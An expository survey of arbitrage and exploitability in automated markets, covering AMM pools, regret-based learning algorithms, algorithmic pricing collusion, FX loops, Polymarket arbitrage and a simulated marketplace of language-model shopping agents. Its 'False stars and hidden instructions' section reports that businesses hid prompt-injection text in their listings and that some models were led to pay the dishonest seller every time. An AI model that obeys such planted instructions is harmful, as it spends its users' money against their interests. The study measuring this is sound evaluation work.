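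*Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) notes that trades between arbitrageurs and pools are still zero-sum if we value the goods at the current market price. At 4 coins a pepper, the pool's 50 peppers and 50 coins are worth 250 coins. After the arbitrageurs' first visit, its reserves are worth 200.

### Fees bring history back

Pools charge fees to make up for these losses. Suppose the pool with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms applies the formula to only 99% of every payment and adds the other 1% to its reserves afterwards. A trader who pays in 25 peppers receives 19.84 mushrooms. If he then pays those mushrooms back in, he gets only 24.60 peppers, and the pool ends with 100.4 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Its reserves now depend on how much people have traded as well as on the price. Splitting a trade also changes the result slightly, since two payments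 of 12.5 peppers would get him 19.83 mushrooms instead of 19.84.

The pool remains inexploitable, since every trade raises the product. But the product no longer determines which trades the pool accepts, so it is now only a weak utility function. When its reserves are equal, the pool will buy a pepper for 0.99 mushrooms or sell one for 1.01. It does not trade at any price in between, although some trades at those prices would also raise the product. The pool now more closely resembles the chooser in *Why Subagents?* who keeps what he has unless an offer is clearly better.

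Fees also allow the pool's price to differ from the outside price. According to the summary of earlier research in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), arbitrage keeps the pool's price within a band around the outside price, and higher fees widen the band. Higher fees protect liquidity providers better but make the pool's price less accurate. *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* estimates that fees reduce arbitrageurs' profits to roughly what liquidity providers would lose without fees, multiplied by the fraction of time that the price gap is large enough to cover the fee.

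*From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026) describes a small live test with two pools of $3,000 each that differed only in their fees. Only the experimenters' own program could trade in them. Arbitrage was more frequent and potentially more profitable in the pool without fees.

### Pools with different prices

Two pools can also have different prices. Suppose each has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms and charges no fee, and a customer buys 20 peppers from the second pool for 25 mushrooms. A pepper now costs 1 mushroom in the first pool and 1.56 in the second. An arbitrageur buys 10 peppers from the first for 11.1 mushrooms and sells them to the second for 13.9, making a profit of 2.8 mushrooms. Each pool then has 90 peppers and 111.1 mushrooms, so their prices are equal.

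The arbitrageur's 2.8 mushrooms came from the customer, who spent 25 but would have spent only 22.2 if he had bought 10 peppers from each pool. Neither pool's product changed. With a 1% fee in each pool, the arbitrageur would stop while one price was still about 2% above the other, so two pools with fees only approximately act as one.

Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of MEV*, looked for such trades on the Polygon blockchain. They counted a transaction if it made at least two swaps, left the arbitrageur with no less of any token and made a profit after fees. The blockchain carries out all the swaps in a transaction or none of them, so the arbitrageur can't complete only some of the swaps. Between 2 and 29 March 2026 they found 360,026 of these trades, worth $334,799 in total, an average of less than a dollar each.

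They also traced 2,526 such trades, from about 12 hours on 4 February 2026, to the earlier transactions that created the opportunities. In 96.7% of cases, a single transaction accounted for more than 70% of the opportunity, as the careless customer's does in the example. One would expect this if arbitrageurs compete to close every gap as soon as it opens.

### Arbitrage against outside exchanges

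Much more money is at stake when the outside price comes from a conventional exchange such as Binance. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* that 19 large arbitrageurs earned $233.8 million before payments to the firms that assemble blocks. The money came from 7,203,560 trades between exchanges and pools on the Ethereum blockchain from August 2023 to March 2025. Three of the arbitrageurs earned about three-quarters of it.

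These figures are less certain than those for Polygon, because only the half of each trade made in the pool is public. Wu and colleagues assume that the arbitrageur completes the other half on an exchange within seconds, and they infer the timing from when each arbitrageur's trades would have been most profitable. The profit isn't strictly guaranteed either, since the outside price can move before the arbitrageur completes the second half.

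In one large pool of ether and a dollar-linked token, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, compared three kinds of estimate for 13 to 29 September 2025:

| | Average daily volume |
|---|---|
| All trades in the pool | $6.4 million |
| Trades identified as arbitrage with an exchange | $2.0 million |
| Trades identified as arbitrage between pools | $0.05 million |
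| Exchange arbitrage predicted by a model with smooth prices | $0.4 million |
| Exchange arbitrage predicted by a model with sudden price jumps | $3.7 million |

The formula σ²/8 comes from a model in which prices move smoothly. Ladóczki and colleagues argue that such models miss most of the arbitrage because the best opportunities come when the price jumps. In one case it jumped by almost $100 in a second. They also think that many arbitrage trades have not been identified as such. But their model assumes that someone is very likely to take every large enough opportunity, so its figure may be too high.

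Whether fees cover the losses depends on the pool and the period. *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* (2024) reports that in most of the largest Uniswap pools, providers earned less in fees than they lost to arbitrageurs. But Milionis and colleagues found that in a Uniswap pool of ether and a dollar-linked token, from August 2021 to July 2022, fees exceeded the estimated loss by about 8% of the pool's value a year. Its providers still lost about 6% over that year because half of their money was in ether, which fell in price.

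## Trading programs that learn from experience

A pool's formula stays the same however much the pool loses to arbitrageurs. Other trading programs change what they do according to what has paid off before. Computer scientists often judge such a program by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout. If action a would earn u(a, t) in round t, and the program actually chooses aₜ, its regret after n rounds is

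R = maxₐ Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(aₜ, t).

A program has low regret if R/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. (The literature calls this "no regret", although some usually remains.)

If a trading program always chooses the action that has earned the most so far, an opponent who can predict its choice can make that action pay 0 and every other action pay 1. The program then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have paid 1 in at least half the rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that the same strategy defeats every rule that doesn't randomise.

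The standard remedy is called multiplicative weights. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and h, and pick a small learning rate ε.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Afterwards, look up what each action would have earned and multiply its weight by (1 + ε)^(payoff/h).
4. Go back to step 2.

With two actions, ε = 1 and h = 1, a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. If the first action pays 1 only in rounds one and two, and the second pays 1 only in rounds three and four, the program chooses the paying action with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3. Its expected total payoff is 1.7. Choosing the same action every round would have earned 2, so the program's regret is 0.3.

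With k actions and ε = √(ln k / n), the average regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is under 2% of the payoff range. The update resembles the one in the betting market, where Helen's share of the wealth grew after each wet day, but with actions in place of traders.

### Overpaying without regret

A seller can take nearly everything a buyer stood to gain, even if the buyer has low regret. Suppose a program values an item at 1 coin and must choose between buying and not buying before it sees each round's price. It buys if buying has so far earned at least as much as not buying. A seller charges nothing for 50 rounds, then 1.99 coins per round for 50 more.

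After 50 rounds, buying is 50 coins ahead of not buying. Each later purchase loses 0.99 coins, but the total stays positive to the end, so the program never stops buying. It finishes with a gain of 0.5 coins, and the seller has 99.5 of the 100 coins that the items were worth to the program. The program's regret is zero, because buying every time was the better of the two fixed actions.

Randomising helps only for a while. Against multiplicative weights, tuned as above, this seller would collect about 72 coins over 100 rounds. If he stretched the same scheme over 10,000 rounds, he would collect about 97% of the full value.

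This is not a money pump, because the program paid 99.5 coins for 100 items that it values at 100. More generally, never buying would have earned zero, so a buyer with low regret can't end far below zero, relative to the number of rounds. The seller can only recover what he first gave away. He also takes a risk, since if the program stopped buying after round 50, he would have given away 50 items and earned nothing.

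A seller who knows that the buyer's value is 1 could earn as much without the trick by charging just under 1 coin every time. The trick helps when the buyer's value varies and the seller can't see it.

### Sellers who can't see the buyer's value

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer whose value for the item is drawn at random each round. In one example, there is an even chance that the value is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The buyer keeps a separate tally for each value. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth an average total of 600 coins to the buyer, and the best fixed price earns the seller an average total of 300.

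The seller can give the item away for 600 rounds and then charge 1 coin. When the buyer's value is 1/4, its tally for buying falls three times as fast as it rose, so it stops buying at that value after 200 more rounds. When its value is 1/2, the tally reaches zero only at the end. The seller collects 200 coins in the first 200 rounds after the price rises, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time, for a total of 400.

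Braverman and colleagues prove that with a richer menu of offers, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full 600. The result holds for any *mean-based* learner, which is one that rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Most standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers.

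The scheme lures the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never overbids, the seller earns less, though still more than from a fixed price. In the example, the seller can then earn 350 coins by charging the buyer its bid and accepting only bids of at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and at least 1/4 after that.

Braverman and colleagues defend the buyer's behaviour on the grounds that it cannot know whether a run of high prices is the new normal or an anomaly. When its value was 1/2, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did when its value was 1/4 and stop at round 800. Their remedy is a buyer that also has low regret towards its own behaviour at lower values. Against such a buyer, the seller can earn at most the revenue from the best fixed price, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round.

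### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is a stricter standard. It is the total extra amount the program would have earned if, for each action, it had used the best single replacement in all the rounds where it chose that action.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows the difference with a game like this one. An outsider chooses a row and a program chooses a column. Each cell gives the outsider's payoff first, then the program's.

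| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the outsider commits to one mixture of rows and the program responds as well as it can, the most he can earn on average is his *Stackelberg value*, which here is zero. He profits only when the program plays Right. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, the program does better with Middle than with Right. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, he earns nothing on average even when the program plays Right.

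The outsider can do much better against a program that picks the option with the highest total so far. He plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. The program starts with Left and has earned 0.5 by round 50. One round of Bottom drops Left's total below Right's, and Middle's total is still low from its losses in the first half, so the program plays Right for the last 49 rounds. The outsider earns 98. The program's ordinary regret is only 0.5, but its swap regret is 49.5, mostly because Middle would have earned it a coin in each of those 49 rounds.

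Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has low swap regret, an opponent can't beat his Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. Low swap regret means that, over the rounds in which the learner played a given action, that action was nearly the best response to the opponent's average behaviour. So in those rounds the opponent earned about what he would have earned by committing to that average, which is at most his Stackelberg value.

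The theorem does not protect the program that bought at 1.99. Deng and colleagues also prove that with only two actions, low regret already implies low swap regret. The seller earned his Stackelberg value, which was nearly 1 coin a round. Low swap regret prevents an opponent from earning extra profit by changing his behaviour over time, but he can still hold to a high fixed price.

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, someone can construct a game in which an opponent beats his Stackelberg value by a lasting margin. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that no other algorithm does at least as well as a low-swap-regret algorithm against every opponent in the long run and better against some. The most profitable way to exploit a given learner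 may be hard to compute, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves hardness results for this problem, but simple schemes like the one above don't need that calculation. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) calls these learners "predictable" instead of exploitable, since their regret stays low throughout.

Any low-regret algorithm can be turned into one with low swap regret. The method, which Hartline credits to Blum and Mansour, runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. Suppose the copy for "buy" recommends buying with probability 0.9, and the copy for "skip" recommends buying with probability 0.3. The program then buys with probability 0.75, because picking the "buy" copy with probability 0.75 and the "skip" copy otherwise, then following the chosen copy, gives the same probability of buying: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The program weights each copy's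 payoffs by how often it takes that copy's action, so each copy's regret covers only the rounds with that action.

### Correlated equilibrium

When several traders all learn this way, their behaviour as a group also satisfies a consistency condition. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide every morning whether to bring a full cart or half a cart of peppers to a small square. Too many peppers ruin the price:

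| | Bob brings half | Bob brings full |
|---|---|---|
| Alice brings half | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alice brings full | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A friend picks one of the three cells other than "both full", each with probability 1/3, and tells each trader only their own part. If Alice hears "half", Bob is equally likely to bring either amount. She expects 4 coins from half a cart and 3.5 from a full one, so she follows the advice. If she hears "full", she knows that Bob will bring half, so following the advice is again her best choice. The same is true for Bob. The friend's probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium*, which assigns a probability to each combination of actions such that nobody gains by departing from their own part once they know it.

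Alice and Bob don't need a common utility function for this. Each likes best the cell where they bring the full cart themselves. A single maximiser would choose its favourite cell every morning, unless it was indifferent between all three. One that cared about total coins would always choose two half carts, which earn 12 coins together, while the friend's scheme earns 10 on average.

*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) connects this equilibrium with arbitrage. If Alice brings half a cart, she presumably thinks that is at least as good as bringing a full one. She should therefore accept a small side bet that pays her the difference between the two, losing 1 coin if Bob brings half a cart and winning 2 if he brings a full one. The bet applies only if she brings half a cart. An outsider can offer both traders such bets for every action and every alternative to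 it.

By the same reasoning as in de Finetti's theorem, the outsider can combine the bets so that he never loses and profits if a given outcome occurs, unless some probabilities give that outcome a positive chance and make every bet at least fair to the person taking it. A bet on "half instead of full" is at least fair to Alice exactly when she has no reason to bring a full cart after hearing "half". So the outcomes without arbitrage are those that can occur in some correlated equilibrium.

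For an outcome that fails, suppose Carol and Dan sell identical mushrooms at a high or a low price. They earn 3 coins each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 4 and the other nothing. The low price therefore earns a seller one more coin whatever the other does. A seller who charges the high price loses a coin on their side bet, again whatever the other does. An outsider who offers both bets collects 2 coins if both charge the high price, and risks nothing.

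Carol might well refuse the bet. If she charges the high price because she fears a price war tomorrow, today's payoffs don't describe her actual choice. Nau and McCardle acknowledge that the market for such bets usually doesn't exist, but argue that players who couldn't imagine such a market could hardly know each other's payoffs precisely, as game theory usually assumes they do. The 1990 result applies to players who care only about average winnings, and *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends it to players who dislike risk.

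### How learners get there

Hartline credits Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) with showing that if every player has low swap regret, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, even if nobody advises them. To see why, suppose the friend picks a past day at random and tells each trader what they did that day. When Alice hears "half", she gains by bringing a full cart instead only if she would have earned more with a full cart on the days she brought half. Low swap regret means that any such gain is small.

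This also limits what an outsider can win from the side bets. Over many days, a trader's total loss on each bet equals what she would have gained by swapping one action for the other. An outsider who offers one fixed bet per action each day can therefore win no more than the traders' combined swap regret.

The record of play converges, but the daily choices may never settle. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players are penalized for a tie. If the players take turns switching to the best reply, they cycle through the six untied combinations forever. Each combination occurs a sixth of the time, and this distribution is a correlated equilibrium, although no single day's play is stable.

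Learners that have only low ordinary regret reach a weaker condition called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no learner would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action, but a learner who had already heard its recommended action might gain by choosing another.

Neither condition makes the group efficient. Carol's regret equals the number of days on which she charges the high price, so low-regret learners in her position end up charging the low price almost every day. Each then earns 1 coin when both could earn 3. Like Wentworth and Lorell's contracts, a contract to keep prices high would benefit both sellers, but it would be a cartel, and their customers would pay more.

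Protecting each trader does not protect the group either. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner can study their algorithms. They prove that even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may earn more by changing his behaviour over time than by following any fixed policy. The sellers choose independently each day, but their average play over many days can still be correlated.

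Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them. In every round, the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's independent choice is a best response to the others' choices. No fast general method for this is known, and they show that any set of algorithms that gives the same protection and has low regret must solve an equally hard problem.

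### Slow learning and changing opponents

These long-run guarantees can remain weak for many rounds. For a seller with ten possible prices, the best bound Hartline gives on average swap regret is about 30% of the payoff range after 1,000 rounds. The bound takes about 920,000 rounds to fall to 1%. These are worst-case bounds, so a program may do much better.

A program's small regret can also let someone else earn a lot. Suppose an outsider earns one coin when he plays Up and the program plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The program earns 0.01 coins when he plays Up and it plays Right, and nothing otherwise. The outsider's Stackelberg value is zero, but if the program's average regret is still 0.005 coins a round, he may be collecting half a coin a round, a hundred times what the program is losing.

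In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a low-regret learner secures at least the value of the game in the long run. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an opponent who knows the learning rule can still force a regret over n rounds of at least a constant times the larger of 1/η and ηn, where η is the learning rate. The learner can minimize this bound by setting η near 1/√n, but its regret still grows like √n.

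Regret also takes the opponent's moves as given. It compares the program that paid 1.99 with a buyer who faced the same prices, so it doesn't measure whether refusing would have brought those prices down. Because regret covers the whole period, early gains can also hide later losses. Over the last 50 rounds alone, that program's regret is 49.5 coins.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) describes an algorithm that meets a stricter test. It keeps regret low on every stretch during which the opponent's mixture of actions stays the same, without being given the stretch's start or end time. It also stays within a budget and prevents an opponent from gaining by manipulation. Given long enough stretches, a buyer using this algorithm would accept the free items and then stop buying soon after the price rose.

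### High prices without an agreement

Low swap regret rules out the high price for Carol and Dan, and Hartline proposes it as a definition of competitive behaviour that a seller can satisfy alone. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that if the first seller uses an algorithm with low swap regret, a second seller can keep prices high with a policy that ignores everything the first one does. Neither seller would gain by changing algorithm.

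Suppose production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 10 coins, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller charges 4 coins with probability 0.55 and 10 coins with probability 0.45. The learner earns about 4.5 coins a round on average if it charges just under 10 and sells only when the second seller charges 10. If it charged just under 4, it would always sell but earn just under 4 coins a round, so it learns to charge just under 10. The second seller then earns an average of 2.2 coins a round. If both competed for every sale, the price would fall to nearly zero.

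*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that this isn't collusion, since one player is competing and the other is not. In the example, the second seller has high swap regret because it could take more sales by charging slightly less than the learner. The objection matters for deciding whom to blame, but customers pay the high price whether or not it counts as collusion.

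Even that asymmetry can disappear if both sellers have only low ordinary regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* cites a 2010 result by Nadav and Piliouras that coarse correlated equilibria of such pricing games can have prices above the competitive level. Hartline therefore wants regulators to test for swap regret, which they can estimate from a seller's prices and sales, without reading its code, if the seller sometimes tries other prices. The test can miss a seller whose costs are unknown, because a high price may look competitive for a firm with higher costs.

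## What has been measured in markets of automated traders

A researcher can detect from prices alone that an outsider could make a sure profit. Finding missed gains also requires knowing what the traders want. Testing for a common utility function requires seeing what the traders buy as a group at different prices and incomes. Researchers who study working markets therefore mostly count arbitrage. Those who simulate a market can also measure missed gains, because they choose what the traders want.

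### Three currencies in a loop

The price of euros in dollars and the price of dollars in yen together imply a price of euros in yen. If a euro costs 1.20 dollars and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 132 yen. If somebody will pay 132.02 yen, a trader with $6 million can buy 5 million euros, sell them for 660.1 million yen, and buy back the $6 million for 660 million yen. That leaves a profit of 100,000 yen, or about $909, which is roughly 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the starting amount.

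Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013), in *Rise of the Machines*, looked for such loops, in both directions, on EBS, the main electronic platform for trades between banks in these three currency pairs. Computers began trading there in 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of the trading in euros for dollars and dollars for yen, and about 80% in euros for yen. Chaboud and colleagues checked the best quotes every second from 3 to 11 in the morning, New York time:

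| Profit from the loop | 2003–2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | about 3% of the time | about 1.5% |
| At least one basis point | about 0.5% | about 0.03% |

In an eight-hour day, the larger opportunities went from about two and a half minutes in total to about nine seconds.

Chaboud and colleagues concluded that algorithmic trading had reduced the opportunities, even after controlling for general time trends and for trading volume and volatility, which also changed over these years. Most of the effect came from computers accepting prices that people had posted. If the dollar moves against the yen and a human dealer is slow to update his price for euros in yen, a computer can trade at the old price before he changes it. The three exchange rates then become consistent again, and the computer profits at the dealer's expense, much as an arbitrageur profits from a pool whose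 formula lags behind the outside price.

Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, dispute this explanation. They argue that algorithmic market making strengthens the barriers that stop arbitrage opportunities from arising, although competition between the programs that post prices creates some. In their view, algorithmic traders don't make prices more efficient by finding and exploiting mispriced currencies. In both accounts, outsiders had fewer chances to profit, either because someone else took the opportunities first or because fewer arose.

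To test the common worry that automated traders all do the same thing at once, Chaboud and colleagues looked at who traded with whom. On more than 95% of days, computers traded with each other less than random matching predicts. Under random matching, if people post three-quarters of the quotes that other traders accept, then three-quarters of the quotes that computers accept should come from people. The likely reason for the shortfall is that computers often wanted to make the same trade, so they couldn't take opposite sides of it. In this case the similarity helped, because fewer loops remained open when the computers' strategies were more alike.

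### When fast traders withdraw

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues (2011) studied the role of high-frequency traders, who use the fastest programs. According to Chaboud and colleagues' summary of the result, these traders did not trigger the crash, but they made it worse by pulling out of the market as conditions became difficult.

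A trader who withdraws is safe from exploitation, like the cook who refuses every exchange. But others may have been relying on him to buy, and if enough traders withdraw together, anyone who has to sell will get a very poor price. Tests for arbitrage don't measure this danger. If the euro suddenly fell by 10% against both the dollar and the yen, to 1.08 dollars and 118.8 yen, the three exchange rates would still offer no opportunity for arbitrage.

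### A converter that works in one direction

Polymarket is a prediction market on the Polygon blockchain. For each possible outcome of an event, it has a Yes token, which pays a dollar if the outcome happens, and a No token, which pays a dollar if it doesn't. In the race between Red, Blue and Green, a full set of Yes tokens pays one dollar, so an outsider can make a sure profit by buying the set for less or selling it for more.

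Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) point out in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* that the trader may have to wait for his money. If the three Yes tokens cost 97 cents in total, he can buy them all, but he gets his dollar only after the race. If the race is a year away, he earns 3.1%, which is less than he would earn in a savings account that pays 4%.

He doesn't have to wait if the No tokens are the cheap ones. Take No on Red and No on Blue:

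| Winner | No on Red | No on Blue | Both together | One dollar plus Yes on Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns are the same, and Polymarket has a program that converts the two No tokens into a dollar and a Yes token on Green at any time before the race. If each No token costs 58 cents and Yes on Green sells for 20 cents, the outsider pays $1.16, gets $1.20 back within seconds, and can then use the same money again. Polymarket has no program for the reverse conversion.

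Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell, for a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. After fees, they found 2,098 episodes in which Yes tokens were too cheap compared with No tokens, and only 36 in which No tokens were too cheap. In an earlier period, when Polymarket used constant-product pools and had no converter, the two kinds were about equally common. This difference is what one would expect if the converter caused it, but the comparison doesn't prove that, because the market also changed in many other ways between the two periods.

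They also examined how long 624 of the episodes lasted. In 366 of them, the prices stayed inconsistent for at least 50 minutes. Among the rest, the median was 16 seconds when Yes was too cheap and 8 seconds when No was, though the second figure comes from only five episodes. The interest that an arbitrageur would lose by waiting may explain why a price gap lasts an hour, so such a gap need not be a failure of the market.

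Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype of the missing converter and showed that it would cost little more to run than the existing one. Before using it, Polymarket would have to keep a final list of the outcomes that can still happen. Some events include placeholders for outcomes that might be added later. A No token on a placeholder that can never win is worth a dollar, so without the list the converter would give money away.

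### Forty million dollars or three hundred thousand

The best-known estimate of arbitrage profits on Polymarket is far larger than those small gaps suggest. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices on events that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included an American presidential election. The most successful account made about $2 million, and the top ten together made about a fifth of the total.

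About $29 million of this came from trades across the outcomes of a single event, and most of the rest from buying or selling Yes and No on the same outcome. To identify these trades, Saguillo and colleagues grouped everything an account bought within about an hour, so the two halves of an arbitrage could be that far apart. If somebody buys Yes for 45 cents, and half an hour later good news raises the price of Yes to 60, she can then buy No for 40 cents, paying 85 cents in total for a guaranteed dollar.

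Her first purchase was a bet, though, and it could have gone wrong. If it had, her loss would not have reduced the total.

Yes and No on the same outcome can hardly ever be cheap at the same moment, because Polymarket treats an offer to sell Yes at 45 cents as an offer to buy No at 55. Anyone who offered No for 50 cents would immediately find a buyer. Gebele and colleagues followed the order books for a week and found that the two sides matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors, which they blame on the data feed. They therefore leave such trades out of their own estimate, and count only two kinds of arbitrage:

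- conversions of No tokens that the trader had acquired within about ten seconds
- full sets of tokens that one trader assembled within ten minutes

For the same year, this gives $291,424, about 1% of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues found across the outcomes of single events. For all events listed by the end of 2025, the total is about $1.12 million. That excludes $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes one evening in December 2025, which looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary trading.

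The lower figure is closer to a sure profit in de Finetti's sense, though it may be too low, since a careful trader could take longer than ten minutes to assemble a set. The larger figure mixes arbitrage with bets that turned out well, so it doesn't measure how much an outsider could have taken without risk. Competition has also reduced the remaining profit. The median profit per conversion fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

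### A team that wins by two has won

Prices of separate contracts can also be inconsistent with each other. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) covers contracts on 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026. One contract pays if team A wins, and another pays if team A wins by at least two points. The second can't pay unless the first does, so it should never cost more.

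Suppose "A wins" costs 62 cents, and 37 cents buys the token that pays if A does *not* win by at least two. The second price values a win by two or more at 63 cents, which is a cent too much. An outsider can buy both tokens for 99 cents:

| Result | "A wins" | "A doesn't win by two or more" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins by two or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A wins by one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |

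The trader makes at least a cent, a return of about 1%, which was also the median return in the data. Cheng and colleagues found 290 such episodes, nearly all during play and mostly in the last minutes, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. The median episode during play lasted 16 seconds. The two-dollar payout never occurred.

An arbitrageur who caught every episode, spending at most $100 each time, would have made only $559.59 in a month. In about three-quarters of cases he couldn't have spent the full $100, because on average only about 15 pairs of tokens were for sale. Cheng and colleagues checked each market only every four or five seconds, so they will have missed shorter episodes. They also discarded 233 apparent opportunities that arose after the game had ended, because the remaining offers were out of date.

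Related contracts are harder to find when the events are less regular than basketball games. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to compare 46,360 pairs of contracts on the 2024 election. Automatic and manual checks removed false alarms and left 13 pairs, from which traders had made about $95,000. The checks couldn't recover pairs that the model had overlooked, so a newer model might well find more.

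Price gaps can last when the contracts are on different platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, attribute this partly to the contracts themselves. A trader can't cancel a Yes on one platform against a No on another, and he has to be sure that both questions mean the same thing. If the platforms settle them differently, he could lose on both contracts.

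### Language models that shop for people

Arbitrage studies can't show whether traders miss gains, because nobody knows what an anonymous account on Polymarket wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which Microsoft researchers avoided this problem by inventing the customers and their preferences. One language-model agent shops for each customer and another sells for each business. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

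A customer values getting everything on her list at twice the average price of the items, and getting only part of it at nothing. If the dishes usually cost $10 and she pays $9, she gains $11 when the order meets her whole list. If she also wanted live music and the restaurant has none, she loses the $9. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and losses and compare the total with the most the customers could have gained.

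When the shopping agents received the three best matches for each request, customers whose agents ran on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash gained close to the maximum. With an ordinary text search, customers gained less, but with most commercial models they still did better than if their agents had bought the cheapest matching dishes without asking about anything else.

Longer lists of search results made things worse. In the market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues compared searches that returned 100 results with searches that returned three:

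| Model | Fall in customers' total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Having more options need not leave a shopper worse off if the shopper can ignore them without penalty. These agents could have ignored the extra results. Most contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, but some chose the wrong ones.

Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its menu. The order of the search results had much less effect, except on one small model, Qwen3-4B, which chose the third of three identical businesses more than half the time.

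A preference for the first offer doesn't let anyone run a money pump, since the customer buys one meal and stops. But it makes her agent's choice depend on the order of the offers as well as on the meals. An outsider who saw only the menus and prices couldn't describe those choices with a utility function unless the agent was indifferent between the offers.

### False stars and hidden instructions

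Some businesses in the simulation falsely claimed that they had won awards, that they had thousands of happy customers, or that people had gotten food poisoning at their rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in their descriptions that imitated an instruction telling the shopping agent to choose them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted it, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. False awards and invented reviews also influenced the two open models.

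These losses have a different cause from those of the job candidate with circular preferences, because even a shopper with perfectly consistent preferences will buy the wrong meal after believing a false claim.

A customer's result depended heavily on which model shopped for her. Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying, or bought from several businesses without comparing them. But these tests compare how well models do the same job, and don't measure how much a weak agent would lose by bargaining with a strong one.

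The market was also much simpler than a real one, because the customers and businesses were invented and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, a restaurant that falsely claimed an award would get bad reviews and might have to give refunds, but it would also have time to learn which lies worked best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the experiment, so the figures for particular models are mostly of historical interest. The bias towards first offers is worth testing again because every model had it, including those that resisted manipulation.

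### Mistakes that don't cancel out

Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* when shopping agents' mistakes would distort prices for everyone. Prices would still reflect what people want if each customer were a small part of the market and the agents' mistakes were independent and as likely to go one way as the other. If 10,000 agents each misjudge a product by about $10 in a random direction, their average error is about 10 cents. But if every model shares a bias that makes its agents overvalue the quickest seller by $1, the average error is $1 however many agents there are.

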